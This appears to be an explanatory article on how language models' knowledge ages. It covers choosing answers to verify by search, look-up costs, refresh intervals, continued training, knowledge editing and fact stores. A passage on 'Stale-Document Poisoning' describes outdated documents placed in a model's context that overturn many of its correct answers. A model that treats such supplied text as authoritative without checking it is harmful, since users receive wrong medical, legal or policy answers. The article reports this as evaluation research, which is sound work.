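An ageing curve estimates how many of a model's answers are out of date at a given lead time, but not which ones. A web search can correct individual answers. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) gave a model 400 questions with and without the option to search. Searching raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, but also increased the text it processed per question from an average of 1,069 tokens to 6,829. A system that can't check every answer should start with those most likely to be out of date.

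### Confidence, history and internal activations

The model's confidence is an obvious way to decide which answers to look up, but a confident answer can still be out of date. Software can calculate confidence from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. If one word gets nearly all the probability, the *entropy* is low and the model counts as confident. This confidence mostly reflects how well the training text supported an answer. Many pages called Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania, so a model whose cutoff came before he left office can still be confident that he is governor.

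The hazard rate needs only a dated record of earlier changes, so it works for any model. Without one, software can estimate how long an answer usually lasts. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes a small language model trained to take a fact followed by the word "lasting" and add a duration, from seconds to centuries. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) proposes sorting questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes. Dividing one by that time in years gives a rough hazard rate, so an answer expected to last four years has a rate of 0.25 per year.

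A third source of information is the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes in each layer while processing text. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a fact has changed since the cutoff. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of most commercial models don't have.

### A classifier for changed facts

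Elbadry and colleagues compared these signals in six open models, using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. For each model, they labelled every fact as changed or unchanged since the cutoff and recorded the activations at the first word of the answer. Their classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all questions about a fact in the same set so that the classifier couldn't reuse a memorized label.

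They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the model. Eleven methods that target confidence, consistency or correctness each averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is repeated. It scored 0.54, because a model can give the same outdated name every time.

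The hazard rate did better than any of these eleven methods, with an AUROC of 0.709 on facts with a recorded change before the cutoff. The classifier reached 0.905 on the same questions. Its lead over the hazard rate was smallest for head coaches (0.92 against 0.81) and largest for company owners (0.81 against 0.65). The classifier also reached 0.777 on facts with no earlier change, which the hazard formula can't rank, so it must be using more than how often each fact has changed.

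A frozen model has no information from after its cutoff, so its activations can hold only clues that a change was likely, such as a recent appointment or the end of a term. Consistent with this, the classifier reached 0.945 on the quarter of facts whose holders appeared most often near dates in Dolma, a large public text collection, but 0.782 on the quarter with the fewest such mentions.

### Ruling out the year and the wording

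A classifier could also score well by using the year in the question, because most questions with changed answers are about years after the cutoff. When Elbadry and colleagues included all years, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. Their main results use only questions about years after the cutoff year, which lowered the AUROC by 0.09 on average. The year may still help the classifier, since an answer has more time to change by 2026 than by 2024.

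The classifier's score might also depend on a question's wording or how famous its subject is. To test this, the researchers used bracketing, which gives two models the same questions about facts that changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The shared wording can't explain this difference.

There are two reasons for some caution about the near-perfect figures. First, the largest comparison used 985 questions, but a fifth of the data is only about 700, so some questions must have come from the training facts unless the researchers rotated the training and test sets. Second, each model had its own classifier, and the classifier for an older model might give higher scores to everything. Facts that had changed for neither model would be a useful control for this.

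Other checks suggest the signal is fairly robust. Rewording the questions changed the AUROC by 0.034 on average. In a larger data set with 18 kinds of fact, knowing the cutoff only to within a year lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84. A classifier trained on the four main kinds of fact scored 0.785 on the 14 others.

### Checking one answer in five

Elbadry and colleagues then simulated a system that can look up only 20% of its answers. These are the shares of changed facts that each signal found, averaged over the six models:

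| Signal | Changed facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Classifier trained to predict correctness | 29% |
| First-token entropy | 45% |
| Hazard rate | 49% |
| Classifier trained to predict change | 63% |

Even with a perfect ranking, checking a fifth of the questions would miss some changed answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least 61% of the questions about later years had a changed answer, so checking a fifth of them could find at most a third of the changes. Averaged over all six models, the maximum is about 71%.

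Some of the simulation's figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Using first-token entropy to choose which answers to check found more than twice as many changed facts as choosing at random, although token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53. The paper also reports 71.7% accuracy after random checks of 20% of the answers, which implies about 65% with no checks, but the counts of each type of answer allow an average of at most 45%. The AUROC results are better evidence for the classifier than the simulated gains in accuracy are.

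A wrong answer about a changed fact also isn't necessarily stale. Most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's labelled errors on changed facts were recall errors, which a look-up would help with too.

The simulation assumes that every look-up returns the right answer, and the results come from small models and cover mainly four kinds of fact. Using the classifier in practice is also a problem because its training labels come from changes after the cutoff, and the researchers split the data by fact rather than by date. One election could therefore change facts in both the training and test sets. A harder test would be to train the classifier on changes up to one date and evaluate it on later ones.

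There is some evidence that activations are also useful in larger models. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of six open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to predict when a model needed outside help. The classifiers generally did better than the models' own reports. But they predicted poor answers of any kind, so they don't show that Elbadry and colleagues' signal for changed facts exists in larger models.

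### When the document is out of date

Looking up an answer helps only if the search finds current information. The models tested on Daily Oracle approached 90% accuracy when they had the article containing the answer, but a search may return an older article instead.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official sources had reversed a recommendation or rule in medicine, law, software or platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a document that had once been accurate. The document made 30% of a Llama model's correct answers wrong, and 37% of a Qwen model's, even though the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. When the prompt said to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These rates come from only about 50 questions per model. Stronger models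 are vulnerable too, and a single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use evidence. They followed old and new documents without adequately checking whether each still applied. This was a severe test because the outdated document was the only one supplied. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a milder test in which two Qwen models received both the old value and its correction. The models still sometimes answered with the old value, but the corrections were invented and often contradicted well-known facts, which favored the old values.

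Putting dates on documents helped only a little. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same for 50 of the reversals and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, the models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A source for look-ups should therefore record when each fact stopped being true, as a good answer key does, as well as when it was published.

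### Assistants that search for themselves

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. The models chose to search for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and their overall accuracy was 61% to 71%. They got none of the questions right without searching. When a simple program ran a Google search for every question and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%.

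Missed searches explain only part of that gap. GPT-5 was right on about 77% of the questions it looked up, so looking up every question would probably have raised its accuracy from 71% to about 77%. That is still well below the 91% it reached with the Google program. Kale's review of the errors mostly found poorly chosen search terms and outdated or weak sources. Few errors came from a model finding the right evidence and failing to use it.

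Newer results are better, but the models still make avoidable errors. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026. With its own search tool, Luna got 93.5% of the open questions it answered right. Every prompt gave the current date and Luna always searched, which may partly explain why it did better than Kale's models.

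In more than half of those searches, Luna opened none of the results and relied on the short extracts shown with them. When asked on August 8 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same fixed search results. Answers based only on extracts were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. That gap might exist because models skip the page on harder questions, but another test suggests that reading it matters. Gemma-4-31B accepted an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page, and in none when the page was already in the prompt. Supplying the page to the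 much smaller Qwen3-8B only halved its errors, from 16 of 49 to eight.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder questions, which often require evidence from several pages. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 70.1% with search and 48.6% without. The leading models often retrieved everything they needed but were misled by conflicting information. This differs from Kale's finding, probably because Kale asked for single facts, while Hu and colleagues included questions that experts had refined until leading models failed.

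### Changes the question doesn't mention

The questions in all these tests are about the changed fact itself, but many users ask for something that depends on it. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked models to suggest veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. Tony Hoare would have been an obvious choice, but he had died on March 5, 2026. The researchers also asked the models directly whether he was alive.

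With their own search tools and a high reasoning setting, the models were typically 27.5 percentage points less accurate on indirect requests than on direct questions about deaths. For people who had left office, the typical gap was 15 points. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 96.5% of the deaths when asked directly but avoided recommending the dead person in only 69% of indirect requests. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 100% and 92%. Ordinary users would see the problem less often than these rates suggest, because Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model, without search, recommended the person every time.

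Most of the errors about deaths happened because the model never searched for anything that would have revealed the death. In a common test setup, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on these requests from 35.5% to 94.5%, mainly because it searched more often.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked older commercial models questions about news from after their cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the questions. But on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, they scored about 0.84 when the question contained a time cue such as "recent" and less than 0.6 when it didn't.

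A system that ranks facts only by hazard rate also handles deaths poorly. A particular person is unlikely to die in a given year, so the system gives the check a low priority, but a death makes the recommendation useless. Phukan and colleagues therefore suggest weighing the chance of a change against how much the answer depends on it.

### When a look-up is worth its cost

The basic rule is to look up an answer when

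chance that it is stale × cost of an error > cost of the look-up.

Kale gives a price of one cent per search. The extra text in Ning and colleagues' test would add about 0.6 cents at their example price of $1 per million tokens. Rounding up to account for the user's waiting time brings the cost of a look-up to two cents. If an error costs 20 cents, Ning and colleagues' example value for an additional correct answer, a look-up is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is outdated is above 10%.

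This assumes that the look-up always works. A more realistic formula is

expected saving = (p × r − (1 − p) × h) × cost of an error,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the chance that a look-up repairs a wrong answer, and h is the chance that it spoils a right one. In a separate test by Kale on facts about the past, search repaired 246 of GPT-5 mini's 363 wrong answers but spoiled 26 of its 244 right ones. That gives an r of 68% and an h of 11%.

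The table compares a perfect look-up with one that has these error rates, at a lead time of 18 months. The hazard rates for headquarters and coaches are invented, and p accounts only for staleness.

| Fact | Hazard rate | Chance stale | Saving, perfect look-up | Saving, imperfect look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters | 0.02 | 3% | 0.6 cents | −1.7 cents |
| Governor | 0.15 | 20% | 4.0 cents | 1.0 cent |
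| Football coach | 0.50 | 53% | 10.6 cents | 6.1 cents |

If each look-up costs two cents, it is worth checking the answers about both the governor and the coach when look-ups are perfect, but only the one about the coach when they are imperfect. At the imperfect look-ups' error rates, even a free look-up does more harm than good when the original answer has less than a 14% chance of being wrong.

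The decision about the governor changes again when recall errors are included. The chance that an answer is wrong for any reason is

p = 1 − (chance of correct recall × chance of no change).

Confidence can help to estimate the chance of correct recall, though it is little help in predicting later changes. If the chance of correct recall is 90%, the governor answer has a 28% chance of being wrong. The imperfect look-up then saves 2.3 cents, slightly more than it costs.

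The values of r and h are rough averages, and they are hard to estimate for individual questions. Ning and colleagues found that the benefit of searching varied widely between questions, but the methods they tested explained less than 2% of the variation. Searching can also make good answers worse in models other than GPT-5 mini. When Wu and colleagues made GPT-OSS-120B search before describing people and other entities, 32% of the answers that had been highly accurate became less accurate.

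Higher stakes don't make an unreliable look-up worthwhile. If a wrong answer about a company's headquarters would cost $500, a perfect look-up would save about $15, but the imperfect one would lose about $42. The system then needs a more reliable source, such as the company's latest official filing, and should read the document itself instead of an extract.

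## Deciding when to refresh the model

Look-ups don't update the model itself. A developer can refresh the model, for example by training it on newer text, so that all of its answers draw on knowledge up to a later cutoff date. Each refresh costs money and can introduce new errors, so it makes sense to wait until enough answers are outdated to justify one.

### A formula for the interval

Let K be the cost of one refresh, including testing and release. Let c be the yearly cost if every tracked answer were stale, and let ρ be the hazard rate. Refreshing every T years costs K/T per year. If each refresh moves the boundary up to the present, the share of stale answers then climbs from zero to about ρT and averages ρT/2. The total is

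yearly cost = K/T + cρT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + cρ/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2K/(cρ)).

If a refresh costs $250,000, c is $10 million and the hazard rate is 0.2 per year, then T = √(500,000 ÷ 2,000,000) = 0.5 years, or six months.

| Interval | Refreshes, per year | Stale answers, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
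| 3 months | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 6 months | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 12 months | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

Refreshing at half or double the best interval raises the total by only 25%, which helps because c and ρ are rough estimates. If the true hazard rate were 0.1, the best interval would be 8.5 months, but refreshing every six months would raise the total by only 6%.

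The cost c should include only the stale answers that reach users. If look-ups catch three-quarters of stale answers, c falls to $2.5 million and the best interval doubles to a year. When the tracked facts include several kinds, cρ is the sum of each kind's cost times its hazard rate. For example, if one kind has a cost of $8 million and a rate of 0.1, and another has a cost of $2 million and a rate of 0.6, cρ is still $2 million and the best interval is still six months.

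The formula assumes that ρT is small. With the exact stale share, 1 − exp(−ρT), the best interval in the main example is 6.2 months. In the exact version, one refresh can save at most c/ρ, or $50 million here, because the answers it corrects eventually go stale again. If a refresh costs more than that (K > c/ρ), the developer shouldn't do it for current facts alone.

### Delay before release

A refreshed model is already out of date when it reaches users. If d is the time between its cutoff and its release, the average lead time is d + T/2 instead of T/2, and the yearly cost rises by about

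cρd.

A six-month delay adds $10 million × 0.2 × 0.5 = $1 million a year, which doubles the total. The extra term doesn't contain T, so in this approximation the best interval is still six months. (The exact version gives 6.5 months and a delay cost of about $0.9 million.) More frequent refreshes therefore can't make up for slow testing. Cutting the delay from six months to three would save $500,000 a year, as much as the refreshes cost.

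The formula also assumes that the product will stay in use indefinitely. If a newly refreshed model has only H years left in service, one more refresh halfway through saves about cρH²/4. In the example, that exceeds $250,000 only when H is more than 8.5 months. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) prove a looser limit on the number of refreshes. They assume only a maximum gain in accuracy from each extra period of training data, not a steady rate of change. With monthly decisions and a maximum gain equal to one month's ageing, the limit is seven refreshes in a year, and zero if the model has five months left.

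### Calendar schedules and triggers

A calendar schedule refreshes the model on fixed dates. A trigger waits for evidence, such as a fall in a monitored score. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argues for triggers that depend on cost as well as evidence. The rule is to retrain when

probability that the world has shifted > cost of retraining ÷ cost of staying with the old model.

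In one of Katz's examples, retraining costs about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day. If a shift has certainly happened, retraining is worthwhile when the forecasts would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If the probability of a shift is only 20%, the break-even point rises to ten days.

Suppose a monitored score for the language model above falls four months before the next planned refresh, suggesting that a reform has made an extra 10% of the tracked answers stale. If so, waiting for the planned refresh costs $10 million × 10% × 4/12, or about $333,000. An early refresh at $250,000 is worthwhile if the extra staleness is at least 75% likely to be real. The true threshold is slightly lower because an early refresh also removes some ordinary staleness.

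Katz wants such triggers to replace calendar schedules, but the case is weaker for a frozen language model than for the demand forecasts in the article. A hotel's booking pattern may stay the same for years, so retraining on a fixed date may achieve nothing. But every year some office-holders will change, and their past rate of change is known. A calendar interval calculated from that rate already takes evidence and cost into account. Triggers are more useful for changes that the rate doesn't predict.

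Regol and colleagues compared the approaches on seven data sets, including flight delays, electricity prices and wildlife photographs. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible replacements, then retrains if that is likely to lower the total cost. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, its total cost was 2% to 19% lower than that of a calendar schedule tuned on earlier data.

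They also tested alarms that respond to statistical changes in the data, regardless of the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, one such alarm, ADWIN, led to one retraining on average whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best schedule, chosen with knowledge of the future, had 5.6 retrainings when retraining was cheap and none when it was expensive. The forecasting method averaged 2.5 and 0.1. The models tested were mostly small classifiers that are quick to retrain, and in the main tests the forecasting method could learn from several earlier models, while a language-model developer may have few comparable versions.

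### False alarms, late labels and bursts

If an evaluator checks a score every week, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. Refreshing the model each time would cost $650,000 a year, more than the whole calendar schedule. To average one false alarm every ten years, the chance per check has to be about 0.2%.

Much of this noise is avoidable because a frozen model's knowledge doesn't change from week to week. The evaluator can record the model's answers to a fixed set of questions once and compare them with the latest answer key every week. Any fall in the score comes from a change in the key, and a person can check whether that change reflects a real event, a correction or vandalism. The questions still need to be replaced occasionally because users' interests change.

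*Late labels* are right answers that arrive some time after the event. If facts change at a hazard rate of 0.2 per year and a database takes three months to record each change, a monitor misses about five percentage points of staleness. Katz suggests watching for earlier signs. In a travel example, a forecasting model predicts that 60% of bookings will arrive at least 30 days ahead, but only 40% now do. The timing of the bookings reveals the problem immediately, weeks before the final totals would. For facts, an evaluator could track how often the frozen model's answers differ from those of a version with web search. Search errors will cause some of the differences, so someone needs to check a sample by hand.

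Bursts of change break the assumption of a steady rate. An election may change many answers on one day, but its date is usually known in advance. Suppose an election one month after a planned refresh will change 5% of the tracked answers. If the developer keeps to the schedule, those answers stay stale for five months, at a cost of about $208,000. Delaying the refresh by a month to include the results makes one interval seven months and the next five, but the extra staleness in the other answers costs only about $14,000.

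For unscheduled events, Katz recommends requiring less evidence of a shift during turbulent periods and more during quiet ones. A practical approach is to refresh the model on a calendar schedule that avoids the weeks just before major elections, and also when a large surprise occurs.

### Which past scores to use

A developer who monitors a model has to decide how much weight to give older results. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested whether a model's latest benchmark score predicts its next one better than the average of all its earlier scores. Using 19 open-source model configurations and 12 data sets with dated examples, they calculated a separate score for each year and, where possible, each month. They also analysed LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. The average errors were:

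| Test | Average of all past scores | Latest score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 data sets, by year | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 35.1% |
| Ten of these, by month | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 19.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, by month | 15.5 points | 8.5 points | 45.1% |

A persistence forecast predicts that the next score will equal the latest one. Its advantage on LiveCodeBench wasn't only due to problems the models had seen in training. When Thomas and colleagues restricted both the history and the predictions to months after each model's cutoff, the reduction was still 39.0%.

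A single month's score can be noisy. On the 12-data-set benchmark, simple exponential smoothing, which averages past scores but gives recent ones more weight, lowered the monthly error to 1.4 points. The latest monthly score also identified the best model less often than the long-run average did, because much of its advantage came from errors that were the same for every model and so didn't affect their ranking.

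Thomas and colleagues found that as the test material got newer, GPT-5.6's scores rose on one set of news questions and fell on a citation task. Many of the material's dates are from before the models' cutoffs, so the results show that test material changes over time and don't measure how fast a model's knowledge ages.

Recent scores are also preferable when a frozen model is tested on current facts, because older scores overestimate its accuracy more. If accuracy is falling by 1.3 points a month, the latest score will overestimate next month's accuracy by 1.3 points, while the average of the past twelve months will overestimate it by about 8.5. The developer can get a better estimate than either by subtracting the expected monthly loss from a smoothed recent score.

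### Retraining and continued training

The most thorough way to refresh a model is to train a new one from scratch on old and new text. *Continued training*, which trains the existing model further on newer text, takes less compute but can cause *forgetting*, the loss of knowledge the model already had. The usual protection is *replay*, which mixes older text into the new training data.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared updating an existing model with training new ones from scratch, using 114 dated collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They updated a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) one collection at a time, using 440 billion tokens in total. They also trained a series of seven models from scratch, about two years apart, which used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, or 2.6 times as much computation.

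Continued training nearly matched the retrained series in perplexity on general web text, as long as half of each update was replay (older text used again) and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, fell over time. With the simplest update method and no replay, perplexity on older months was about 8.5% higher than for a model trained on all the text at once.

The right amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a 1995 software library, but hurt with PyTorch, a 2016 one, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. No update method beat retraining on every test. Perplexity doesn't measure how many stale answers an update would correct.

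If continued training cut K by the same factor of 2.6, the best interval in the earlier example would fall from six months to 3.7 months, and the yearly cost, excluding the cost of delay, would fall from $1 million to $620,000. The real saving would be smaller because each update would still need testing and release.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, measured the effect on answers. They trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. One machine with eight GPUs was enough, and accuracy stopped improving within the first third of training in the two models they checked. They then tested the models on the news questions from Daily Oracle. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

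| Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, before the cutoff | 16.0% | 10.6% | +5.4 points |
| True or false, after the cutoff | 18.7% | 14.1% | +4.6 points |
| Multiple choice, before the cutoff | 6.8% | 6.3% | +0.5 points |
| Multiple choice, after the cutoff | 7.6% | 3.6% | +4.1 points |

On the true-or-false questions, the models improved slightly more on old events than on new ones, so the gain may have little to do with newer knowledge. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of learning, because the models improved about 3.5 points more on new events than on old ones. Both gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers reported the best of several training settings for each model.

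Models lost many right answers even though the net changes were small. Across all their training runs, Öncel and colleagues estimate that models lost about 0.6 right answers for each additional one gained. Some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses that didn't repeat, especially on true-or-false questions. The new web pages also acted as a form of replay, because 60% to 70% of their addresses had appeared in earlier collections. An update that used only newly written articles might cause more forgetting.

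### Editing single facts

*Knowledge editing* changes a model's weights to replace one fact at a time, such as the name of a governor. Repeated edits interfere with one another, so the method may be less suited to a short list of changed facts than it seems.

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge editing on 506,035 questions about facts that Wikidata's volunteers added or changed between February and July 2024. Three methods that edit selected weights (ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT) broke down within a few hundred updates. WISE, which was designed for long sequences of edits, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the pre-editing level within 10,000 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning of small add-on weights did better than the editing methods, particularly when the researchers blended each new set with the previous one.

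Wikidata records far more changes than most developers need. A list of 1,000 tracked facts with a hazard rate of 0.2 produces about 200 changes a year, which is still close to the number at which the weaker methods failed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found poor results under realistic conditions. Edits took effect in 9.3% of cases on average for all methods but one, which reached 40.5%.

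Newer methods are more stable. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its method left scores on most general tests close to their original levels after 10,000 edits, while scores with other methods fell sharply after 5,000. But general tests can miss important damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, didn't change, but on facts Anand hadn't edited, its preference between its own answer and a supplied document varied 36% less from one fact to the next. It had become worse at choosing when to rely on a document, which would be a serious problem for a system that depends on look-ups.

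Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though every edit still appeared successful. A developer who tested only the edited facts would have missed this decline.

How the developer presents new facts greatly affects how well the model retains earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small Qwen model twenty invented facts in sequence. When they trained it on the same statement of each fact repeatedly, it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly at the end. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. In a separate test, whether the model could still use an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later ones, and how they had taught the earlier fact made no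 clear difference. Even 46% is too low for a product, although invented facts that contradict common knowledge are a hard test.

### A maintained store of current facts

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and store facts that change in an external database, which the system searches before it answers. Thede and colleagues gave five models access to a database of question-and-answer pairs covering all the updates. The models correctly answered almost all of the stored questions, 79% of reworded questions and 66% of questions written in the style of characters such as a pirate. Searching at most doubled the time per answer.

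The store barely helped with questions that required combining two changed facts. The search found both facts in only about 10% of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. *KARLA* (2026), which tests another system that stores facts outside the weights, reports two other kinds of error: choosing the wrong entry, and giving the memorized answer instead of using the right entry.

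A store also needs a rule for removing old values. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, explains that an ordinary search scores the old and new values of a fact as almost equally relevant and doesn't identify which is current. Yadav's store, MemStrata, retires the old value when a newer statement about the same property contradicts it. It answers in about two seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for systems in which a language model checks the results. The rule relies on the newer statement being correct, so it needs a trustworthy source. If old values aren't removed, the store becomes a source of the kind of outdated documents that misled models in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

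A limited list can be cheap to maintain. At one cent per search, checking 1,000 facts every month costs $120 a year, plus the time to confirm about 200 changes. With a hazard rate of 0.2, an average of 0.8% of the entries would be out of date.

A store works best alongside less frequent refreshes. In the earlier example with two kinds of fact, the fast-changing facts accounted for a fifth of c but 60% of the cost of staleness. If a store handled them perfectly, cρ would fall from $2 million to $800,000, and the best refresh interval would lengthen from 6 to 9.5 months. Continued training would then cover the many facts that nobody thought to put in the store. Current evidence gives little reason to choose weight editing over either method for routine updates.

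### Scoring old facts again

Testing a refreshed model only on new facts can be misleading. At a lead time of 18 months, the earlier model answered 720 of 1,000 questions correctly but got none of the 200 changed facts right. If a refreshed version gets 150 of the changed facts right but loses 90 previously correct answers, accuracy on the changed facts rises from zero to 75%, while overall accuracy rises only from 72% to 78%. Without the losses, overall accuracy would have reached 87%.

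The developer should therefore put the same questions to both versions and report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The test needs facts that changed since the old boundary, facts that stayed the same, and dated questions about the past. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) shows why the dated questions matter. When Google's Gemma-2-9B was trained further on facts that change over time, it kept its knowledge of past answers that were replayed during training. For similar facts that were not replayed, it lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. Such a model might correctly name a team's current coach but no longer know who coached the team in 2019.

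Anand's results are a reason to also test general abilities and the use of supplied documents. If the developer updates the model repeatedly, each update needs to be retested after later ones, which can damage it. *ForgetBench* (2026) retests every past edit at each later stage. The developer should also remeasure the boundary for each subject, since an update may have covered some subjects much better than others.

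### A published record of currency

Missing dates make a model harder for others to test. Öncel and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen3 models out of their main results because the company doesn't publish a cutoff date, and they had to assume one for a separate test. A developer could avoid this by publishing a short record with each version. The example entries below are for an invented model.

| Entry | Example |
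|---|---|
| Version and release date | Version 4.2, September 1, 2026 |
| Method of refresh | Continued training, half new text and half replay |
| Stated cutoff and its meaning | June 30, 2026, the date of the latest training text |
| Measured boundary for office-holders | May 31, 2026 (range: April to June) |
| Measured boundary for economic figures | March 31, 2026 (range: January to April) |
| Test questions and answer key | 1,000 facts, with the key as it stood on September 15, 2026 |
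| Settings during the test | No web search; current date in the system prompt |
| Recall of office-holders at the boundary | 90% |
| Hazard rate for office-holders | 0.2 per year, from changes before the boundary |
| Answers changed since version 4.1 | 150 from wrong to right, 90 from right to wrong |
| Store of current facts | None |
| Next refresh | March 2027, or sooner if an extra 10% of answers go stale |
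| Reason for the last refresh | Scheduled |

The last two entries follow Katz's advice that a developer should be able to explain the evidence and costs behind each retraining. The developer should keep old records online so outsiders can compare versions and check whether earlier estimates were right.

With this record, a user can estimate the model's accuracy on any later date. For a question about an office-holder at the end of November 2026, the lead time is six months and the chance of no change is about 90%. Multiplying that chance by the model's 90% recall gives an expected accuracy of 81%. If the user needs at least 75%, accuracy will fall below that level around the end of April 2027, so a refresh in March would come just in time if the developer releases it within a few weeks.
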